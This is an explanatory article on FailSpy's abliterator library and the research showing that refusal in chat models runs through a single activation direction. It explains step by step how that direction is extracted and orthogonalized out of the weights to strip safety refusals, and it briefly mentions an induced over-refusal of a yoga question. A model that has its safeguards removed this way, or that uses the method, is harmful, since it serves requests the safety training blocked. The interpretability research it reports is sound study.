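# FailSpy's abliterator library and the removal of refusal by weight orthogonalization

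## What the abliterator is and the finding it implements

The abliterator is a small Python library for removing a chat model's tendency to refuse requests. The pseudonymous developer FailSpy released it in May 2024. The library computes a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusal, lets the user test the model with that pattern suppressed, and then edits the model's weights, without retraining, so that the pattern no longer appears. The library's documentation, *abliterator.py* (FailSpy, 2024), presents it as a general tool for removing features from models, though all the worked examples concern refusal.

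The abliterator library implements a finding by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues, who had reported a few weeks earlier that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations.

### Refusal, activations and directions

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input text into output. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers, while others publish them, as Meta does with its Llama models and Microsoft with its Phi models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model open-weight when its weights are freely available for download, after which people can use and change it without the original developer's oversight. FailSpy's method needs access to the weights because it changes them.

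After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. These examples teach it to follow instructions and to refuse those the developers consider harmful. Refusal is therefore a learned behavior, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Someone who downloads the model gets this behavior with the weights and can alter it by changing them.

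When the model processes a text, it first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds an activation, a list of numbers that in larger models runs to several thousand entries, and it passes these lists through a stack of layers (28 of them in Google's Gemma 7B, for instance). A layer has two parts. Attention draws in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a small neural network known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives: each computes a list of its own and adds it to the existing one. If xᵢ stands for the activation of the token at position i as it enters a layer, then the two steps, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set them out, are

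x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ at the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer only adds to the total, whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If r̂ is an arrow of length one, the dot product r̂ · x measures how far an activation x extends along it. To compute the dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, and earlier studies had found directions for sentiment, humour and truth. If positive sentiment is a direction, a cheerful sentence produces activations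 that extend further along it than those of a gloomy sentence. The direction normally involves many entries in the list, so no single number represents sentiment. One can still remove the concept by itself, much as one can erase how far north a point on a map lies without changing its east-west position.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi and Obeso first tried to find the refusal circuit, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal, but got only a rough outline that gave them little insight. As they recounted in a post of 27 April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they then turned from the model's components to the concepts that pass through the residual stream. They guessed that very different kinds of harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the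 feature should stop the model from refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Both predictions held when Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed a separate refusal direction for each model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

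Removing the direction was the newer part of the finding. Other researchers had already made a model refuse more often by adding a harmfulness direction, as the team acknowledged in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* after readers raised the point. An earlier attempt to steer a model away from refusal had worked on multiple-choice questions but failed on free text. The team used "refusal direction" as a convenient label, cautioning that the direction may represent harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognise as a concept. The experiments establish how the model's behaviour changes when the direction is removed, and FailSpy needed only that result.

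Publishing the result meant publishing a new jailbreak, a way of defeating a model's safeguards, but the researchers argued that this added no new risk. Anyone could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, and the untuned base versions of all the models were already public. They hoped that further evidence of how brittle the safeguards are would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models. Their argument is fair for determined people but weaker for everyone else, since the team itself described the new method as simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted Arditi as feeling "a bit torn" about whether a public platform should carry models without refusals.

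### From a post to a library

FailSpy had a working version within ten days. On 6 May 2024 the developer uploaded *kappa-3-phi-abliterated* to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. It was an edited copy of Microsoft's Phi-3, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and FailSpy described it as the original "with reduced ability to 'refuse'". On 7 May FailSpy followed it with *llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), an edit of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This release included a notebook, a document that mixes code and commentary, which FailSpy called a cookbook. The method takes little computing. FailSpy wrote in a discussion thread titled *Ablation Code release* that the small model served to get the technique mostly right before renting a powerful machine "for an hour to do the bigger models".

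Over the following weeks, FailSpy released a second edit of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 under the name of Cognitive Computations, a group that publishes open models, and then a third version of the 70-billion-parameter model without releasing a second. The model card for the third generation, which survives in a copy titled *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, included a promise of a "refined library coming soon". FailSpy also applied the method in reverse to make *Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct-abliterated-v3-geminified*, a parody of Google's Gemini meant as the "polar opposite" of the other models.

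The library appeared on 21 May under the MIT licence. FailSpy called it "exceedingly barebones", compared it to a glorified notebook, and wanted to release a template early so that others could help improve it. FailSpy planned to automate more of the work and to move beyond the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so that users could add traits to a model as well as remove them. The last recorded code change was on 28 May, a week after the first. On the same day FailSpy released *Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024), a version that modifies only one layer.

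FailSpy has probably not touched the code since. The *abliterator* entry in SourcePulse, an index of software projects, lists the last change as a year old and the developer's responsiveness as inactive. That age is rounded, so FailSpy could have made a small change later in 2024 or early in 2025, but could not have kept developing the library. Interest continued after development stopped, with the project's GitHub stars rising from 19 at the end of its first week to 536 by the time of the SourcePulse entry. Arditi's team credited FailSpy with reproducing and extending their method.

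### The word, and the case against fine-tuning

FailSpy coined the word "abliterated". In the model card for *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct-abliterated-alpha*, FailSpy called it "a fun play-on-words" that combines "ablate", which researchers use to mean removing part of a model to see what changes, with "obliterated". FailSpy also wrote there that the name was meant to distinguish abliterated models from the fine-tuned "uncensored" models people were already sharing.

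On the same card, FailSpy explains the preference for ablation over fine-tuning. FailSpy thought ablation's main advantage was that it needs much less data, but called its "most valuable aspect" that it removes one specific tendency while leaving as much as possible of the original model's knowledge and training intact. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once to fit new examples, and the model may pick up the style and errors of those examples. Ablation gives it no new answers to imitate. FailSpy still considered fine-tuning "the go-to for broad behaviour changes" and suggested that people might combine the two, in either order. The researchers' method supports the first advantage, since it uses small sets of prompts and no sample answers. For the second, FailSpy offered impressions from use rather than measurements, and conceded that the edited model seems more prone to hallucination (confidently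 inventing facts).

No statement by FailSpy about the risks of removing refusal can be found. The warnings in the model cards concern quality. In the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, for example, FailSpy warns that the model may have untested quirks and may still refuse requests or lecture the user about ethics. In the later cards, FailSpy describes refusing user requests as an undesirable behaviour to remove and does not discuss what people might do with a model that does not refuse.

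### What TransformerLens supplies and what the library adds

Software for running a language model usually takes in text, returns text, and discards the activations computed in between. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models), lets a researcher read the residual stream at any layer and token, and change it while the model runs. FailSpy built the abliterator on TransformerLens, so it works only with models that TransformerLens supports. In *Ablation Code release*, another developer complained that TransformerLens uses extra memory and fails to release all of it, and FailSpy agreed that large models need a powerful machine.

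The abliterator mostly adds bookkeeping, which matters because the method involves much trial and error. Every layer yields a candidate refusal direction, and only testing can show which works best. The library therefore runs the model on the two sets of prompts once and stores the activations and any edits made so far, in a file if the user wishes, so that later experiments can start from the stored values. FailSpy described the purpose as making sure "you aren't repeating yourself 1000 times just to try one little experiment".

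Edits can also be temporary. A user can apply a candidate direction for a single test, and the library then restores the original weights. For large models, a lighter variant leaves the weights unchanged and suppresses the direction in the activations as the model runs, which makes the scores somewhat less precise.

The library runs the edited model on test prompts and scores how strongly it leans towards words typical of refusal, such as "cannot", and towards words typical of compliance, such as "Sure". A promising direction lowers the refusal score and raises the compliance score. To check for damage, the library also compares the edited model with the original on harmless prompts, where nothing should have changed, and reports the average squared difference. None of these numbers measures whether an answer is useful or fluent but empty. FailSpy included a function that prints sample answers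 so that a person can check that the model has not "completely derailed".

### How far the practice has spread

People were removing refusals from open-weight models well before Arditi's post and FailSpy's library. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 as uncensored. The number of newly created uncensored models began to climb in April 2023 and went from 42 to 872 by March 2025. The rise started a year before Arditi's post, so FailSpy's library did not contribute to the early part of it.

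The later growth in uncensored models also has several causes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to March 2026, excluding the many compressed copies that other users made. Developers produced the originals by abliteration, fine-tuning, and merging models. According to 10a Labs, this took some knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, and developers usually relied on fine-tuning or a Python workflow around TransformerLens, the kind that FailSpy's notebook and library supported. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. Output rose from about 89 new original models a month to about 338, and by the first quarter of 2026 Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of them.

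FailSpy's term "abliterated" has spread more widely than FailSpy's code. In *The AI Threat We’re Not Talking About*, Hunter and Hughes (2026) introduced "abliterated AI" to Lawfare's legal and policy readers as a term they would need, and noted that companies now advertise guardrail removal as a service. Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". That figure includes models made with Heretic and fine-tuned models, as well as any derived from FailSpy's notebook or library, and the tags alone do not show how many there are of each.

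## How harmful and harmless prompts reveal a refusal direction

FailSpy's library and the research behind it both find the refusal direction from the model's activations on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The user records the activations, averages them for each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

### Why the method needs two sets

The activation from a harmful prompt reflects not only harm but also the prompt's subject and the fact that it is an instruction in English, formatted as a chat message. Averaging activations over many harmful prompts evens out the differences in subject but keeps what the prompts have in common. Most of that is also present in the average over harmless instructions, so subtracting the harmless average leaves mainly what differs between the two sets.

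Researchers call the result the difference-in-means. If μ(harmful) and μ(harmless) are the two mean activations at a given layer and token, then

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector r̂, which has length one and records only which way r points.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of r̂ with the harmful mean is 6.4 and with the harmless mean 1.4, so the two averages lie 5 apart along this direction. If the chat layout added (10, 10) to every activation, the means would become (14, 15) and (11, 11), and r would still be (3, 4).

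Researchers usually record activations at the end of the prompt, where the chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. The method has hardly changed since 2024. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

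Arditi and colleagues computed their means from 128 prompts of each kind and used another 32 of each to choose among the resulting directions. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from public test sets that safety researchers use to check whether models refuse. In the library's documentation, FailSpy uses 512 prompts of each kind as an example and recommends keeping the original harmless mean when recomputing directions after an edit, so that the unaltered model remains the standard for normal behaviour.

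### Choosing among the candidates

Since each layer has its own pair of averages, the user has to choose among many candidate directions. Arditi's team tested how much the model still refused harmful prompts after each candidate was removed, whether adding the candidate made it refuse harmless prompts, and how far removing the candidate shifted next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The team discarded candidates that could not induce refusal or that shifted those probabilities beyond a fixed limit. It then chose the remaining candidate whose removal left the least refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same three tests.

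The library's built-in search is looser. It tries each candidate direction on a handful of test prompts and ranks them by the score for refusal words such as "cannot", ignoring the score for words of agreement. Comparison with the original model on harmless prompts is a separate, optional step, and the search does not test whether adding the direction causes refusal.

Scoring replies by the words they contain is fast, but it can mistake a reworded refusal for an answer. An edited model may say "Sure" and then change the subject, or suggest asking a professional, without using the word "cannot". When directions are ranked by this score, one that only changes how the model phrases its refusals can come first. Even people find some replies hard to classify. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked how to get rid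 of bed bugs. The model said that as an AI it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information, and three annotators could not agree on whether this was a refusal. Earlier research on refusal directions also relied on matching phrases, so it shares this weakness with FailSpy's library.

### A direction for mood

The same subtraction can isolate traits other than refusal. FailSpy used it to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule, an edit of Llama 3 with a permanently gloomy manner. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, FailSpy ran 1,024 harmless Alpaca prompts with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called for grumpy, irritable replies. Because the requests were the same in both runs, their subject matter cancelled exactly, and the difference reflected the instruction to be grumpy.

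FailSpy then strengthened this direction in the model instead of removing it. When a user wanted ideas for a niece's birthday party, MopeyMule's output suggested balloons or maybe some cake, followed by a sigh and a question about what the point was. FailSpy compared the edit to putting a prompt into the model's weights, because the model behaves as though the grumpy instruction were always present.

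The method therefore finds whatever separates the two sets of prompts. FailSpy knew what that was for MopeyMule because only one thing changed between the runs. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in several ways at once, so the refusal direction is harder to interpret.

### Topic, harm and refusal

Sets of harmful prompts are mostly about subjects such as weapons and hacking, while Alpaca contains many more requests about ordinary matters. Much of the difference between their average activations may therefore reflect topic rather than refusal. Comparing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject should cancel the topic and leave a purer refusal direction.

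In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tried matching harmless prompts to harmful ones by topic on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, and it failed. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless counterparts for each, pairing hacking, for example, with defensive security. With 400 unmatched Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, the extracted directions cut refusals from ten out of ten test prompts to none at six different layers. With the matched prompts, the model always refused at least nine of the ten.

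Petrov argues that the edit had no effect because the matched difference was about ten times smaller than the unmatched one. That can only be right if the edit uses the difference at its original length, and Arditi's team used r̂, which has length one however short r is. A small difference could still cause trouble because random variation between prompts would distort its direction more. Petrov found that one version of the matched directions lined up somewhat less well with a separate sample of refused and answered prompts (60 per cent on average, against 69 per cent for the unmatched directions), but a gap of that size hardly accounts for total failure. The study also covers only one model, with an unusual architecture, and extracts several directions at once by a more elaborate method than plain difference-in-means.

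Other evidence suggests that a refusal direction does not mainly reflect the topic of the prompts. Joad and colleagues labelled the subjects of the prompts behind eleven refusal directions and found that the prompts for every type of refusal covered many subjects. They then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so the separation of topic from refusal was incomplete. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used harmful and benign prompts with closely matched wording. A classifier given only surface features of the text did little better than chance, but one given the model's internal state could still distinguish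 the two kinds of prompt. That model has a different architecture from the ones FailSpy edited, and detecting harm in a model's internal state does not guarantee that removing a direction will change its behaviour. Still, the result makes it unlikely that matching topics would remove all information about harm from the internal state.

Harm and refusal are harder to separate, because chat models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the fixed tokens of the chat format. At the earlier token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the later one by whether the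 model would refuse. Since the refusal direction is usually taken from the later tokens, this suggests that it has more to do with refusing than with recognising harm.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The model could apparently be pushed towards refusal without coming to treat the request as harmful.

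A reader of the team's LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces the word "No", the direction may encode words of refusal more than a decision to refuse. The researchers largely agreed, calling the direction's name "mainly a functional description" and suggesting that the direction may work in a shallow way by eliciting such words.

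The test has also proved fragile. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of one Qwen model's judgments and 23 per cent of a Llama model's. When the researchers repeated the Llama test at a controlled strength, with a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none. They also found that refusal depends on harm in two of the four models they examined and on broader moral content in a third. In the fourth, it depends on one of the two, but it was unclear which. The separation of harm from refusal has nonetheless become a starting point for safety research. *HARC* (2026), for instance, proposes training models in a way that ties the two directions together, to make the models harder to jailbreak.

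Another way to reduce the confusion is to sort prompts by whether the model refuses them. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* for four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They used 1,946 prompts, including borderline ones, and subtracted the average for prompts the model consistently answered from the average for those it consistently refused. Removing the resulting direction made all four models comply more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. The cleaner contrast may have failed to give a clean direction because of the type of model, since the team also found that refusal can be determined partway through a reasoning model's chain of thought.

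### One direction or several

Subtracting two averages always gives exactly one direction per layer and token, so the method cannot show whether other directions also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by optimisation. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it stopped refusals without changing replies to harmless prompts, and adding it caused refusals.

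In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the researchers found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal. Any mixture of them with positive weights also tended to control refusal, though less dependably as the number of directions grew. The researchers called the set of these mixtures a cone. They also observed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one changes what later layers compute. They therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong when the others were removed, and found several. In one Gemma model, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

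Removing the optimised direction found in their search also suppresses refusal, but with less harm to truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did about 40 per cent less damage on average than removing the difference-in-means direction. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably contains some information unrelated to refusal.

A search for any direction that works could find ones the model never normally uses. To check one of their independent directions, the researchers looked for text that would suppress it when added to a prompt. They found such text, and it got past the model's refusals 36 per cent of the time, so inputs can at least influence that direction. But all the searches used the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledged that this might limit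 how distinct the mechanisms they found were.

The evidence for a single refusal direction is strongest for refusals that come from safety training. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one direction was enough to suppress these refusals, and using more dimensions helped little when inducing them. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also distinguishes refusals due to lack of knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more, and in a matched pair of prompts, each direction shifted the stated reason towards the corresponding kind of refusal.

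Joad and colleagues found support for both sides in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied eleven types of refusal, including declining crime-related requests, declining to act as though the model had a body, and declining questions too vague to answer. The directions for these types were clearly different, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. But adding any of them strongly enough made the models refuse almost every prompt, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. They traced this to a core of internal features that all the types share, alongside others specific to a style or subject. The directions' effects were easier to tell apart at moderate strengths.

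Removing directions showed the differences more clearly. Taking out a direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated most safety refusals but left between about a tenth and a half of the refusals based on missing information or abilities. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) reviews this literature and calls the evidence for a single direction "mixed", but adds that removing refusal may not require several directions even if a model represents it in several dimensions. FailSpy aimed to stop safety refusals, and removing one direction can stop many of them even if refusal as a whole is more complicated.

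How many refusals a direction reverses depends heavily on the prompts used to build it. Joad and colleagues tested directions on a pool of prompts that mixed all eleven types. Directions built from a single type reversed at most 14 per cent of the Gemma model's refusals, while the best one built from varied prompts reversed 81 per cent. Chance also played a part, since in one Qwen model, directions built the same way from different random samples of prompts reversed anywhere from 17 to 64 per cent.

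## How orthogonalization makes the removal permanent

Once the user has a refusal direction r̂, they can remove it in two ways. Directional ablation removes it from the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Weight orthogonalization changes the weights so that the model no longer writes along r̂. The two methods have exactly the same effect when applied throughout the model.

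### Removing the direction while the model runs

Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the dot product r̂ · x. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and the formula subtracts it. With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part to subtract is (1.2, 1.6) and x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r̂ with x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x′ has no part along r̂.

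The software repeats this at every layer, because a later layer could write the direction back. It also does this for every token, because attention carries information between tokens.

Ablation subtracts from each activation exactly as much r̂ as it contains. Subtracting a fixed amount from every activation would be simpler, but when Arditi's team tried this informally at particular layers, they could not reliably stop refusals while keeping the model coherent. In comments under the team's post, Arditi tentatively suggested that this is because refusal seems more like a switch, while sentiment comes in degrees. Pushing a model towards negative sentiment therefore makes sense, but for refusal it makes more sense to turn the feature off, as ablation does, than to push it below zero.

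Ablation can also shift harmless prompts, since their normal value along r̂ may not be zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts averaged 6.4 along r̂ and harmless ones 1.4, and ablation moves both to 0. Young counts this among the method's weaknesses and cites an experiment on RWKV, a recurrent model, which produced nonsense under plain ablation but stayed coherent under a variant that allowed for the offset.

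### Moving the removal into the weights

Ablation at run time lasts only while the software keeps intervening. If someone loads the same model file in an ordinary program, the refusals return. To publish a model that works in any program, FailSpy needed to put the change into the file itself.

Attention and the MLP each end with a matrix W, which turns the component's internal result into the list of numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalization applies the same subtraction to that matrix:

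W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Each column of W is the matrix's output for one unit of a single input, so the formula removes the r̂ component from each column. Suppose W has the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1). Their dot products with r̂ are 2.2 and 1. Subtracting 2.2 × r̂ from the first column and 1 × r̂ from the second leaves W′ with the columns (−0.32, 0.24) and (2.4, −1.8).

Multiplying a matrix by the input (1, 1) adds its columns, so W gives (4, 1). Removing the r̂ component leaves (2.08, −1.56). The edited matrix W′ gives (2.08, −1.56) directly, so its output has no r̂ component to remove.

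The subtracted matrix r̂r̂ᵀW has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector, r̂. In a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, the edit may alter all 16 million entries, but 8,000 numbers determine the whole change, 4,000 for r̂ and 4,000 for the multiples. A matrix that writes into 4,000 dimensions can still write into 3,999 of them after the edit, so the loss is proportionally much smaller than in two dimensions, where both columns of W′ lie on one line.

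The edit involves no training, since the computer does the arithmetic once instead of reducing an error step by step. Repeating the edit with the same r̂ changes nothing. No one can reverse it from the edited file alone, because the file no longer contains the multiples of r̂ that the edit subtracted (2.2 and 1 in the example). Restoring the refusals requires the original weights or new training.

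The subtraction must act on the matrix's output, not its input. This is easy to get wrong when the matrix is square, because its inputs and outputs then have the same length and the program reports no error. Young audited an unrelated tool by the developer jwest33, also called abliterator, and found that it edited square attention matrices in the wrong space.

### Why the two methods are equivalent

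The proof relies on the residual stream being a sum. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes the stream at any layer as the token's embedding (the list of numbers that first represents the token) plus every attention and MLP output so far.

Let P be the operation "remove the part along r̂", so that ablation turns x into Px and the weight edit turns W into PW. Applying P to a sum is the same as applying it to each term and adding the results, so P(a + b) = Pa + Pb. Applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so PPa = Pa.

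Now compare a model under run-time ablation with a model whose weights someone has edited.

1. Both start from the same stream. If e is the original embedding, ablation turns it into Pe, and an edited embedding matrix supplies Pe to begin with.
2. Suppose the two streams agree at some later point, and call their common value s. It has no part along r̂, so Ps = s.
3. The next component reads s in both models. With its original weights it would write some list w. Under ablation the stream becomes P(s + w) = s + Pw. In the edited model the component writes Pw, and the stream again becomes s + Pw.
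4. The streams therefore still agree, and the same step carries the agreement through every remaining layer to the output.

Arditi called the weight edit "just a nice trick" for building the ablation into the weights, and "mathematically equivalent" to it.

The equivalence holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. This includes the embedding matrix, the output matrices of attention and the MLP in every layer, and any output biases, which are fixed lists of numbers that some models add to a component's output whatever the input. If the output is Wz + b and the edit changes only W, then b still adds its own part along r̂ for every token. Llama 3 has no such biases. Matrices that only read from the stream need no change, because nothing along r̂ is left for them to read. In practice, rounding makes the match inexact. FailSpy released edited weights in bfloat16, a compact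 number format with between two and three significant digits, so tiny components along r̂ remain.

### Editing only some layers

By default, FailSpy's library applies a direction to all the layers it can write to. The user can instead supply a list of layers or protect some from change, an option FailSpy included because "sometimes some layers are troublesome no matter what you do". The documentation mentions layers but not the embedding matrix, and Young also left the embeddings unchanged when testing this kind of edit.

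Skipping the embeddings breaks the strict equivalence but probably matters little. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the fixed tokens that end a chat prompt. A token's embedding is the same in every prompt, so the embeddings of these tokens contribute the same amount whether the request is harmful or not.

Skipping layers is more serious, because a layer's output depends on the whole request. The extreme case is version 3.5 of FailSpy's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which edits only one layer. A summary by the hosting service Featherless, *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024), describes the aim as a more precise edit. The model has 161 matrices that write to the residual stream: an attention output and an MLP output in each of its 80 layers, plus the embedding matrix. Editing one layer changes at most two of them, and all the others can still write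 along r̂.

Orthogonalizing one layer's weights has a different effect from ablating at that layer at run time. Suppose that earlier layers have written 3 units along r̂ and this layer adds 0.5. Ablating the activation as it leaves the layer removes all 3.5, while orthogonalizing the layer's weights removes only the 0.5. Arditi mentioned that ablation matters only in a narrow range of layers and that the team ablated everywhere because this was clean and simple. That remark concerns run-time ablation, so it gives only indirect support for editing the weights of one layer.

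A single layer could still be enough if it writes most of the refusal signal, or if later layers write theirs only in response to it. An intervention's position also determines how much of the model it can influence. *Centered Ablation* (2026) examines ablation after the last layer. Neither later layers nor the attention of later tokens can read the altered activation there, so the change can affect only the conversion into next-token scores.

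A full edit stops every layer from writing along r̂, which also removes any information there unrelated to refusal. A partial edit leaves most of the weights unchanged, but the untouched layers may restore what the edited ones no longer write. Young points to earlier ablation studies in which later layers partly compensated for a missing component. Version 3.5 is a poor test of this trade-off because it also fixed faults in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so any difference in behaviour from version 3 could come from either change.

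### Why the projection cannot induce refusal

The directions r̂ and −r̂ give the same edit, so reversing the direction does not make a model refuse more. The formula uses the direction twice, so the minus signs cancel: (−r̂)(−r̂)ᵀ = r̂r̂ᵀ. Taking the harmless average minus the harmful one therefore gives the same W′. The library's search for directions has an option named "invert", which FailSpy does not explain. If it only flips the sign, it makes no difference to this edit.

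FailSpy described the Gemini parody, *Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct-abliterated-v3-geminified*, as "orthogonalized". Orthogonalization against the refusal direction could not have made it the opposite of the abliterated models. FailSpy must have used some other operation, which the model card does not identify. A copy of the card refers generally to a "refined methodology" and links to the notebook FailSpy published with the abliterated 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

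One possibility is amplification. *Centered Ablation* writes ablation with an adjustable strength s:

x′ = x − s(r̂ᵀx)r̂

At s = 1 this is ordinary ablation. A negative s enlarges the part along r̂, and s = −1 doubles it. In the earlier example, doubling would raise the harmless average from 1.4 to 2.8, still well below the original harmful average of 6.4. Because amplification multiplies the existing part along r̂, it has the least effect on prompts where that part is small.

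Another possibility is to add a fixed vector to the activations, as Arditi's team did to induce refusal. Adding the unscaled difference r, which has length 5 in the example, moves the harmless average from 1.4 to 6.4, the original harmful average. To make this shift permanent, a developer needs somewhere to store a constant, such as an output bias, which Phi-3 lacks in its original form. Amplification needs only altered matrices, which suits a model published as a set of edited weights. FailSpy also described the gloomy direction in MopeyMule as "induced and amplified". Amplification therefore seems more likely for the geminified model, though this is a guess.

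Removing a direction at run time is equivalent to removing it from the weights because removing it twice has the same effect as removing it once. Amplification is different, since doubling twice gives a factor of four. Amplifying the direction at every layer of a running model would enlarge the early contributions repeatedly, while applying the same factor to the weights enlarges each contribution only once.

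### Where real architectures complicate the algebra

Removing part of an activation makes it shorter, and models are sensitive to length. A normalization step usually rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. In a common form, RMSNorm, this step divides the activation by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. A shorter activation is divided by a smaller number, so the parts that remain are proportionally larger after normalization.

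The effect can be noticeable even for small components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that switching off one attention head in the last layer of a small model could reduce the size of the residual stream by around 5 per cent. A fully edited model and a model under run-time ablation are still equivalent, since they have the same streams and normalize them in the same way. But in both, removing r̂ also changes the scale of information unrelated to refusal.

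Some later methods therefore restore each row of the edited matrix to its original length, which undoes a little of the removal. In the worked example, the rows of W have lengths of about 3.16 and 2.24, and those of W′ about 2.42 and 1.82. Restoring the old lengths multiplies the rows by slightly different factors, which changes the directions of the columns. The column (2.4, −1.8) then regains a component of about 0.11 along r̂, compared with 1 before any edit.

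Models that normalize a component's output before adding it to the stream have a different problem. Young identifies Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as models of this type. The normalization's gains are applied after the edited matrix and can bring r̂ back. For example, if the edited output is (2.08, −1.56), which has no part along r̂, and the gains are 1 and 0.5, the result is (2.08, −0.78). Its dot product with r̂ is 0.62 before the division by size. Only equal gains would keep it at zero. Run-time ablation avoids the problem because it acts on the stream after the gains are applied.

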